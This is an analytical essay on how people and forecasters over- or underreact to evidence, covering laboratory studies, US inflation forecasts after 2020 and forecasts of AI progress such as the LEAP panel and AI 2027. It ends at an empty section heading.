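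The same pattern appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chances of winning. They overreacted to baskets early in the game, which reveal little about the result, and underreacted to baskets near the end.

The researchers did not know the correct probabilities in betting and financial markets, so they used a property of Bayesian forecasts. When a Bayesian forecaster changes a probability p, it should be because they learned something, which on average reduces the uncertainty p(1 − p). Over many questions, the average sum of squared changes in p must equal the average fall in p(1 − p). If a question starts at 50%, the squared changes through its resolution should add up to 0.25 on average. In sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index, probabilities moved too much long before the outcome was known. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved too little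 or about the right amount.

A forecaster with a record of past revisions can run the same check. An average total above the starting value of p(1 − p) suggests overreaction, and an average total below it suggests underreaction.

### Jumps and small steps

People adjust how much they revise their beliefs to suit the evidence. In *An approximately Bayesian delta-rule model explains the dynamics of belief updating*, Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010) asked people to predict numbers from a series whose average occasionally jumped. Participants gave an outcome more weight when it was far from their prediction, and less as similar outcomes accumulated, although individuals differed considerably.

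*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives the formula for a model of this behaviour. The model moves its prediction by a fraction α of the latest error, where

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Ω is the probability that the average has just jumped, and τ is the uncertainty about the current average relative to the noise in the outcomes. Suppose outcomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 300, predictions have a standard deviation of 10, jumps have a 10% chance and τ is 0.1. An error of 5 gets a weight of 0.11, an error of 30 gets 0.51, and an error of 40 gets 0.97. τ is high after a jump because the model has few observations from the new regime, and τ falls as more arrive.

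A forecaster who gives every new observation the same weight cannot both adapt quickly to a change and be as accurate as possible when conditions are stable. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. With a weight of 0.2 on each new price, the forecast is still about $1 too low after ten days. A weight of 0.8 closes most of the gap in two days, but once the average price is stable again, it makes the expected squared error 67% higher than it needs to be, compared with 11% for a weight of 0.2.

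However, *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters in a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions made frequent, small updates, while weaker ones tended to repeat their first judgment or make rare, large revisions. This fits the laboratory results if most news about a geopolitical question is weak. But the finding is a correlation, and it arises partly because forecasters who made small updates started from better forecasts, which needed less correction. The tournament is good evidence against making large revisions as a habit, but much weaker evidence about how far to revise in the unusual case where the regime has probably changed.

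### Rational explanations

Some researchers argue that apparent overreaction can be rational. People may arrive at an experiment expecting change because the world outside often changes. *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* describes earlier work in which people assume by default that abrupt changes can happen, even when the environment is stable. This could explain why participants reacted to noise in Afrouzi's experiment and in the stable version of Kremer's. It explains the urn results less well, because the transition probability stayed on the screen throughout. Participants would have had to keep distrusting that number through Li's 20 sequences.

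Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, show that regime changes can make rational forecasts look biased. Suppose inflation is 2% in the current regime and would be 6% in another, with a 10% chance of switching next year. The rational forecast is 2.4%, which will be 0.4 points too high in every year without a change and 3.6 points too low in the year of the change. These errors average zero in the long run, but an economist with ten years of data and no regime change would conclude that the forecasters were biased.

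Economists call this a peso problem. In the early 1970s, traders in forward contracts priced the Mexican peso below its fixed exchange rate with the dollar. This looked like a persistent mistake until 1976, when Mexico let the peso float and it lost almost half its value.

This is a good reason to distrust conclusions from short records. But the forecasters in Hajdini and Kurmann's theory always know which regime they are in and are unsure only about future ones, so the theory cannot explain why someone would be slow to notice a change that has already happened. When Hajdini and Kurmann applied the theory to US data, their test could not decisively reject rational forecasting, but the periods of over- and underreaction in their model were generally quite different from those in surveys of professional forecasters.

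A forecaster can fail a common test for bias and still forecast well. Economists often test for overreaction by checking whether outcomes tend to fall short of forecasts after upward revisions and exceed them after downward ones. In *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, Frank, Gao and Yang (2023) applied this test to machine-learning forecasts of company earnings. The models used regularisation, which makes forecasts less sensitive to their inputs to avoid fitting noise. The models' forecasts showed almost no bias one year ahead but strong overreaction two years ahead. Human analysts underreacted somewhat at one year and had almost no bias at two. Yet over 1986–2019 the models' mean squared error was 7% lower than the analysts'.

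Regularisation itself pushes forecasts toward underreaction. The overreaction in their theory comes from forecasters revising in response to noise in the data. However, the theory assumes that each forecast depends only on the latest signal. A forecaster who combined all the signals optimally would make errors that revisions could not predict. Relying on the latest signal alone is close to the mistake that Afrouzi and colleagues find in people, so it is debatable whether this overreaction should count as fully rational.

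Both objections make it harder to conclude from predictable errors that forecasters are irrational. They do much less to explain the results of the urn and card experiments, where researchers compared people's answers with a known correct answer.

### Which error to expect

Massey and Wu's estimates give a rough idea of how large each error might be. The table applies them to two blue balls in a row and compares the implied answer with the correct probability of a switch.

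| | Regimes rarely end (q = 2%) | Regimes often end (q = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signals (d = 1.5) | Correct 7%, people 18% | Correct 52%, people 43% |
| Clear signals (d = 9) | Correct 65%, people 57% | Correct 97%, people 82% |

People are likely to overcorrect after a single bad year in a field that has been stable for decades, if the evidence is a few noisy or closely related outcomes. Long-range forecasts are especially prone to this. People are likely to undercorrect when regimes change every few years and many clear results arrive quickly. In mixed cases, the tendencies to overcorrect and undercorrect partly offset each other, and the estimates suggest mild undercorrection.

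Griffin and Tversky, whose work Massey and Wu built on, found that people pay too much attention to how extreme a sample is and too little to its size. If a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, 32 heads in 60 tosses is better evidence that the side is heads than 4 heads in 5 tosses, but people find the smaller sample more convincing. A forecaster might therefore overreact to the first large miss of the year, and then underreact when a long run of moderate misses confirms the change.

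These predictions are less certain for real forecasting than for urn experiments. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts more overreaction in complex environments, and most real environments are more complex than two urns. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* adds that the usual pattern for weak and strong signals does not always hold when people neglect several features of a problem at once.

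Hindsight makes the predictions harder to test. People call a year a regime-change year only once they know that the regime changed, and in such years even an ideal forecaster tends to look slow. In the earlier run-length example, the ideal forecaster put only a 21% chance on a new regime after the first large error. That looks like undercorrection if the regime did change and overcorrection if it didn't. A fair test of whether people overcorrect has to include surprises that turned out to be false alarms.

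## What economic forecasters did after 2020 and 2021

US inflation after the pandemic gave forecasters a chance to make both errors. It surged in 2021 after decades of stability, stayed high for about two years and then fell, so they had to notice the change and later its end. Quarterly surveys recorded their central forecasts and their stated uncertainty, so each can be checked separately.

### The size of the miss

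*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) puts average inflation in 2021 at 6.93%, calculated by averaging the monthly changes in the consumer price index (CPI), each expressed as an annual rate. The corresponding forecasts averaged 3.89% in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly poll of private-sector economists, and 3.83% at the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. The Cleveland Fed's estimate of current inflation, which is updated daily with new oil and petrol prices, averaged only 4.49%. Five machine-learning models that used about 128 economic series up to December 2020 averaged 3.00%.

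These figures show how widespread the failure was, but they are not directly comparable. Each survey average mixes forecasts made early in the year with forecasts made in its last months, when most of the data were already out. The FOMC also projects a different index, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). That index rose by 5.96% by the same method, so the committee's average shortfall was about 2.1 percentage points rather than 3.1. Although Stevanović labels the survey's figures as forecasts for the whole year, they match its forecasts for the quarter in progress. The 3.89% therefore mostly shows how badly economists misjudged a quarter that was already half over.

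In December 2020, the median FOMC projection for core PCE inflation in 2021 was 1.8%, according to the Chicago Fed. The median in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), published that February, was also 1.8%. Actual inflation was 4.5%, and the 2.7-point miss was nearly ten times the committee's average one-year-ahead error before the pandemic. On average, the Philadelphia Fed's panelists had given inflation of 4% or more a probability of 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400, according to the full tables in *Survey of Professional Forecasters, First Quarter 2021* (2021).

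### Slow to move the centre

Over the rest of 2021, forecasters raised their inflation forecast for that year sharply, but mostly because prices had already risen. Their forecast for 2022 is a better guide to whether they thought the regime had changed. The table shows the median core PCE inflation forecast from the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) and the next two surveys, *Lower Current-Quarter Growth, Followed by Stronger Growth over Subsequent Quarters* and *Forecasters Project Slower Growth with Lower Unemployment*. The figure for early 2022 comes from MNI's *Forecasters Increase Inflation Views*.

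| Survey | Forecast for 2021 | Forecast for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| May 2021 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| August 2021 | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| November 2021 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Early 2022 | – | 3.1% |
| Outcome | 4.5% | 4.7% |

Between February and November, forecasters raised their forecast for 2021 by 2.3 points and their forecast for 2022 by 0.4 points. In effect, they treated about five-sixths of the surprise as temporary, but all of it persisted in 2022.

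Forecasters made the same mistake when predicting one quarter ahead. In the four surveys of 2021, their median forecast for the next quarter's CPI inflation was between 2.1% and 3.0%. When those quarters arrived, they raised their estimates to 3.2%, 5.2%, 4.6% and 5.5%. Four consecutive forecasts had been too low by more than a percentage point, which was a strong reason to recentre.

The FOMC did only slightly better. In December 2021 its median inflation projection for 2022 was 2.7%, against 2.5% in a survey of the banks that trade directly with the Fed and 2.3% in the Philadelphia Fed's survey. The Chicago Fed points out that the committee had more recent data than either survey. The three forecasts moved closely together throughout, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

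Stevanović argues that forecasters could have known better at the time. By December 2020, an index of supply-chain pressure was four standard deviations above its average, oil prices were recovering fast and policy was very loose. A statistical correction borrowed from the 1970s, which Stevanović first tried in May 2021, would have closed most of the gap. But few people were paying attention to inflation. Google searches for the word and coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* stayed flat for the first four months of 2021, and FOMC statements focused mainly on the labour market.

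Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge*, are more cautious. They examine the International Monetary Fund's forecasts, which repeatedly underpredicted core inflation from early 2021 to mid-2022. Among advanced economies, forecast errors in 2021 were larger for those that had announced larger stimulus packages in 2020, and the size of the packages was public. However, the correlation comes mainly from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, which also had very tight labour markets. Koch and Noureldin conclude that forecasters' larger mistake was overestimating how much supply could expand. It is fair to say that forecasters should have seen more risk of high inflation, but much less clear that they should have made it their central forecast.

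### Disagreement

As the surge developed, forecasters at first disagreed more. Stevanović reports that the interquartile range of the Philadelphia Fed's panel, the spread of the middle half of forecasts, rose from 1.39 points in February 2021 to 2.27 in August, then fell to 1.25 in November. In the Blue Chip survey of business economists, the gap between the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts rose from 0.8 points in January to 1.5 in June, then fell to 0.2 by December, when little of the year was left to forecast.

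One would expect this if forecasters were all learning the same thing at different speeds. But the uncertainty remained even as their forecasts converged. In November the Philadelphia Fed's panel agreed more closely than it had in February, forecasting inflation of about 4.6% for the current quarter. Prices rose at an annual rate of more than 8% in every month of that quarter.

Disagreement measures how far apart people's central forecasts are, which doesn't necessarily show how unsure each person is. Ten people can all say "2%, give or take 3", or each be certain of a different number. Panellists also come and go, which weakens survey averages. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) warns that standard ways of combining forecasts can make a change in the panel's membership look like a change in its beliefs.

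### How uncertain forecasters said they were

The Philadelphia Fed also asks each panellist to divide 100% among ranges of possible outcomes, such as inflation of 2.0% to 2.4%. The economist Marco Del Negro used these answers to estimate a standard deviation for each panellist from 1982 to 2022 in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The average standard deviation for next year's output growth doubled in 2020. The average for next year's inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, although most panellists raised their central forecasts sharply.

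Part of this contrast may come from the questionnaire. *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* (Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro, 2022) records that the survey's output ranges changed in 2020, while its inflation ranges had stayed the same since 2014. In 2021 the output ranges ran from below −12% to 16% or more, but the highest inflation range was "4.0 percent or more". A forecaster who feared 8% inflation could not distinguish it from 4% in the survey, so researchers had to assume how far above 4% the probability extended.

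The questionnaire is only part of the explanation, however, because forecasters barely used its top range for the year ahead. In November 2021, they gave core PCE inflation of 4% or more in 2022 an average probability of 2.4%, according to the Philadelphia Fed. If each range is treated as its midpoint, the panel's combined forecast had a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points in February. By November, after nine months of surprises, the mean had risen to about 2.5% and the standard deviation had risen by about 10%, to 0.71 points.

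The outcome of 4.7% was three standard deviations above the November mean. Forecasters could have brought it just inside a 90% interval either by nearly doubling the standard deviation, to 1.3, or by raising the mean another percentage point with the same standard deviation.

### Stated uncertainty and actual errors

To test whether forecasters state the right amount of uncertainty, Del Negro computes the following ratio for each forecast:

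(outcome − mean of the forecast distribution)² / variance of the forecast distribution

The ratio of squared error to stated variance should average 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. A forecaster who states a standard deviation of 0.7 points and misses by 1.4 has a ratio of 4. One such miss proves little, but an average of 4 over many forecasts means the typical error is twice as large as the forecaster claims.

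For forecasts one to two years ahead, the average ratio was between 2 and 4 for both output growth and inflation. Forecasters' standard deviations should therefore have been about 1.4 to 2 times as large. If errors were normally distributed and the ratio were constant, 90% intervals would have covered only 59% to 76% of outcomes. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the average ratio was below 1, so forecasters were somewhat too cautious.

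The estimates are very imprecise because the panel's members all forecast the same outcomes, so its thousands of answers cover only about 41 annual outcomes from 1982–2022. For output growth, the ratio is clearly above 1 only at horizons of more than six quarters. For inflation, the 90% interval includes 1 at every horizon, so forecasters may have judged inflation uncertainty correctly on average.

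The amount of overconfidence researchers find also depends on their method. The more common method fits a beta distribution to each forecaster's answers. Bassetti and colleagues instead let the data determine the shape of each distribution and allow for rounded answers, and they find only about half as much overconfidence at long horizons. When they leave out the pandemic, they still find overconfidence at long horizons and caution at short ones, but the size of the pattern changes, especially for inflation.

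Forecasters' stated uncertainty can be right on average but too low in some periods and too high in others. Del Negro's *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) tests whether errors grow in proportion to stated uncertainty. A coefficient of 1 means that forecasts with a 50% larger standard deviation also have 50% larger errors, while a coefficient of 0 means that the size of the errors is unrelated to stated uncertainty.

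| Horizon | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| More than five quarters | Not distinguishable from 0 | About 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Three quarters or less | Not distinguishable from 1 | Not distinguishable from 1 |

Forecasters can recognise an uncertain period once they are in it, but they cannot tell a year or more ahead that one is coming. They doubled their stated uncertainty about output in 2020, which was probably a useful warning about the next few quarters but a much poorer guide to later years.

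### Whether forecasters overshot

Forecasters who overcorrected for 2021 would have predicted too much inflation once it began to fall. The FOMC's inflation projections from the first two Decembers, as reported by the Chicago Fed, were all too low.

| Projection made in | Year projected | Core PCE projection | Outcome | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 2021 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 2.7 |
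| December 2020 | 2022 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.8 |
| December 2021 | 2022 | 2.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| December 2021 | 2023 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0.8 |

From December 2022, the committee's projections were close to the outcomes again. Private forecasts were too low again in early 2024. In February, forecasters expected CPI inflation of 2.5% for that year, but by May they had raised this to 3.1%, according to CFO Brew's *economists predict inflation will dip below 3 in q3* (2024). The Chicago Fed's averages for the period ignore the direction of errors, so we can't rule out that forecasts were briefly too high in 2023. But there is no sign that professionals' forecasts stayed too high.

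Based on the laboratory results, we would expect undercorrection only if the evidence was clear. By late 2021 it was fairly clear, but forecasters still treated most of the surge as temporary. This is one episode, though, and the Chicago Fed notes that later events, such as the invasion of Ukraine, may have caused some well-founded forecasts to fail.

Households behaved differently. The Chicago Fed compares one-year-ahead CPI forecasts from Blue Chip's survey of economists at investment banks with those from the University of Michigan's and the New York Fed's household surveys. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points. For the last column, the Chicago Fed first subtracted each group's average pre-pandemic error.

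| Group | June 2013 to February 2019 | April 2020 to December 2023 | April 2020 to December 2023, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (Blue Chip) | 0.70 | 2.57 | 3.01 |
| Households (Michigan) | 1.22 | 2.18 | 2.48 |
| Households (New York Fed) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.49 |

Before the pandemic, households' inflation forecasts were much less accurate than professionals'. Households then raised their expectations earlier than professionals did, and remained more accurate until the first half of 2023. One explanation is that they expected inflation to stay where it was, which describes the New York Fed's respondents well. Forecasts made this way are too low while inflation rises and too high while it falls. These households probably did overshoot as inflation fell, but their average error was still slightly lower than professionals' because the surge lasted so long. If the surge had ended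 within a few months, the professionals' approach would have looked much better.

Extrapolation explains only part of this, however. Households' expectations began to rise as soon as the pandemic started, before inflation did. Respondents to the Michigan survey also expected inflation to fall from its peak, but more slowly than professional forecasters expected.

The last column shows what can happen when forecasters keep using an old correction after a regime change. Before the pandemic, all three groups predicted too much inflation, by 0.51 to 1.74 points on average. Subtracting that bias reduced their average errors in the period used to estimate it. In the pandemic period, the same correction improved the forecasts of the New York Fed's households only slightly. It made professionals and Michigan's households less accurate, because their upward bias had partly protected them from predicting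 too little inflation.

### Memories of the 1970s

Older households seem to have raised their inflation expectations faster than younger ones. In February 2021, before any large surprise in the inflation data, the median respondent over 60 in the New York Fed's survey expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, while the median respondent under 40 expected 3.0%. Stevanović reports that by the middle of the year the older group expected nearly 6%, while the younger group stayed below 5% all year. The gap was around half a point before 2020, peaked at almost two points in mid-2021, and had essentially vanished by 2024.

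Stevanović explains this with a theory by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, in which people learn how inflation behaves mainly from the years they have lived through. Each person estimates a normal level of inflation and how persistent departures from it are. Their forecast is then

normal level + persistence × (current inflation − normal level)

Suppose an older person who remembers the 1970s has learned a normal inflation rate of 4% and a persistence of 0.7, while a younger person has learned 2.5% and 0.4. When inflation is 2%, they forecast 2.6% and 2.3%, a difference of only 0.3 points. When it rises to 5%, they forecast 4.7% and 3.5%, a difference of 1.2 points. The older person starts with a higher forecast and treats more of the surge as lasting. As younger people live through a surge of their own, their estimates catch up, which fits the disappearance of the gap between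 older and younger people by 2024.

Older respondents also stated less uncertainty than people under 40, typically by one to two points, and this remained true during the surge. Their central forecasts were better, so in this case it would have been a mistake to trust the group that stated the most uncertainty.

The age comparison does not prove that memory was the cause. People over 60 differ from people under 40 in many other ways, including what they buy, and Stevanović did not control for these differences. The fact that the gap widened in 2021 is better evidence than the gap itself, because a group that always predicts high inflation will look prescient whenever inflation rises. Stevanović also cites laboratory work by Salle and colleagues in which participants' beliefs changed durably after they experienced a simulated history of inflation. This supports a causal link, although not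 necessarily one large enough to explain the gap.

Stevanović's own experiment is less convincing. In it, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o used the same data to forecast 2021 inflation as two personas, an economist who had worked through the 1970s and one whose career began in the mid-2000s. The experienced persona gave higher forecasts early in the year, and the difference shrank as data accumulated. Both models had trained on text from after 2021. Stevanović assumes that this knowledge affects both personas equally and so cancels out, but that is doubtful, because the text may have included reports that people who remembered the 1970s were quicker to expect inflation, and the models may have applied this only to the experienced persona.

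If memory was the reason older respondents were closer to right in 2021, it probably also made their forecasts too high for years before that. The New York Fed's respondents as a whole overpredicted inflation by an average of 1.74 points between 2013 and early 2019, and older respondents generally gave higher figures than younger ones.

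## What forecasters of AI progress got wrong and how they revised

Inflation fell back after about two years, so economists had only one surge to adjust to. AI progress has outpaced most forecasts since at least 2022, which has given forecasters several chances to catch up. Many gave numerical forecasts on known dates, so we can check who was wrong, in which direction, and how much they revised their forecasts.

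### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group had given to four AI outcomes that occurred.

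| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on all four AI questions. But they also expected more progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts' optimism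 about their own fields would produce the same pattern, so their better AI forecasts may owe little to a better understanding of AI.

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

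### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year in a survey by the publication AI Digest. Most were fairly junior and followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The figures in the table come from an analysis of the survey results by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The last column covers only the roughly one-third of participants who chose to give 80% intervals.

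| | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
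| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

This group did well on benchmarks, though it badly underestimated Cybench and somewhat overestimated SWE-bench. Across all questions, about 77% of its intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. But the hundreds of answers covered only seven outcomes, and the average hides a serious failure on revenue.

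The survey also recorded a case of overcorrection. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, within a month of the benchmark's release. The median forecast for the end of 2025 went from about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement to about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI's analyst overshot by more, expecting a score clearly above 50% and regarding 75% as reasonable. The announced score was also less reliable than it looked, because o3 scored only about 19% when Epoch AI ran the test itself. Even with the overcorrection, the median forecast was more accurate after the announcement than before it.

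### Forecasts for 2026 and later

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also began surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the institute asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

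A reader commented that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so a little luck could make a large difference. But luck is unlikely to explain a five-year forecast coming true within weeks. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, gives an even higher best score of 53% for the end of 2025. Todd published the following comparisons in October 2026.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
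|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

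Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks, but still predicted that a FrontierMath score in the nineties would come more than three years later than it did.

The mathematics forecast in the last row comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. LEAP's experts had been more optimistic than the researchers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, or about 6% a year if the chance were constant. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing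 new insights.

Although forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in some areas, most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Level, growth and scale

People can misjudge a growing quantity by starting from the wrong level, assuming the wrong growth rate, or thinking on a scale that makes steady growth look like something else.

The 2025 revenue forecast combined an outdated starting figure with an underestimate of growth. The organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If participants took $4.7 billion as current, their forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8 times. In proportional terms, the outdated figure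 therefore accounts for roughly half of the miss and the underestimate of growth for the other half.

A starting level that is too low makes a forecast too low by the same proportion at every horizon, but the error from a wrong growth rate increases with the horizon. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, and often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

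Todd also describes an error of scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles every six months and has just gone from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects it to gain another two points every six months will forecast 10% in 18 months, but the score will be 32%.

Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so log odds are a better scale for high scores. On that scale, the survey's participants expected a gain of about 1.1 in 2025 on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but the actual gains were 2.1 on Cybench and 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified. No change of scale could have corrected both errors, because participants had misjudged how the pace of progress would differ between benchmarks.

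### How far people moved

LEAP's participants forecast how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. On their scale, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average forecasts of people who answered both times.

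| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Almost as many made large moves down as up, which is odd because they all watched the same nine months of news. Some of these moves were probably noise in how people answered.

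The averages do not show that people underreacted, because benchmark scores are only weak evidence about society in 2040. Someone could reasonably have expected scores to rise this fast while doubting that the gains would change society much.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a system can complete at a given success rate. Length here is the time a skilled person needs. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

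Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had recently estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, which would have given 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The group also thought Mythos was above the long-term trend, so part of the May jump may be luck. But LEAP's forecasts look too low even without that jump. This fits the laboratory finding that people underreact when signals are clear and conditions change often.

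Superforecasters have revised their forecasts the most, and they no longer look more sceptical than experts. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' date. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the 80% level by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects asked different questions of different people.

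The Forecasting Research Institute has since published two more survey waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Neither repeats the question about AI's importance, and the later one closed on 7 July, so we do not know how the panel responded to the autumn's mathematics results.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

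In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what had happened. By February 2026 they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

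AI 2027 overestimated progress on some measures and underestimated it on others. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score only reached 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than in the scenario, though its annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 the scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

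The single percentage depends heavily on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, some of which had done badly, so the increase from 65% can't be attributed to acceleration alone.

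After nine months at 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, progress was about three months behind the scenario. That error is much smaller than the median AI researcher's error on mathematics or Todd's on FrontierMath. *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors considered most likely, in which events came earlier than in their median forecasts.

Their later revisions went in both directions. In April 2025 Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030. By December Lifland's median for a slightly easier milestone was early 2032. That milestone was an "automated coder" so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Three months later the median for the automated coder was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Over the same three months Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029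 to mid-2028.

The forecasts moved earlier partly because METR had revised its measure, new models had continued the fast trend, and the two forecasters had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to about four. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If the horizon doubles every four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months. One forecaster's move two years later and then almost two years earlier is weak evidence of overreaction, especially since part of the first move came with a new forecasting model rather than with news.

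### Which forecasts people score

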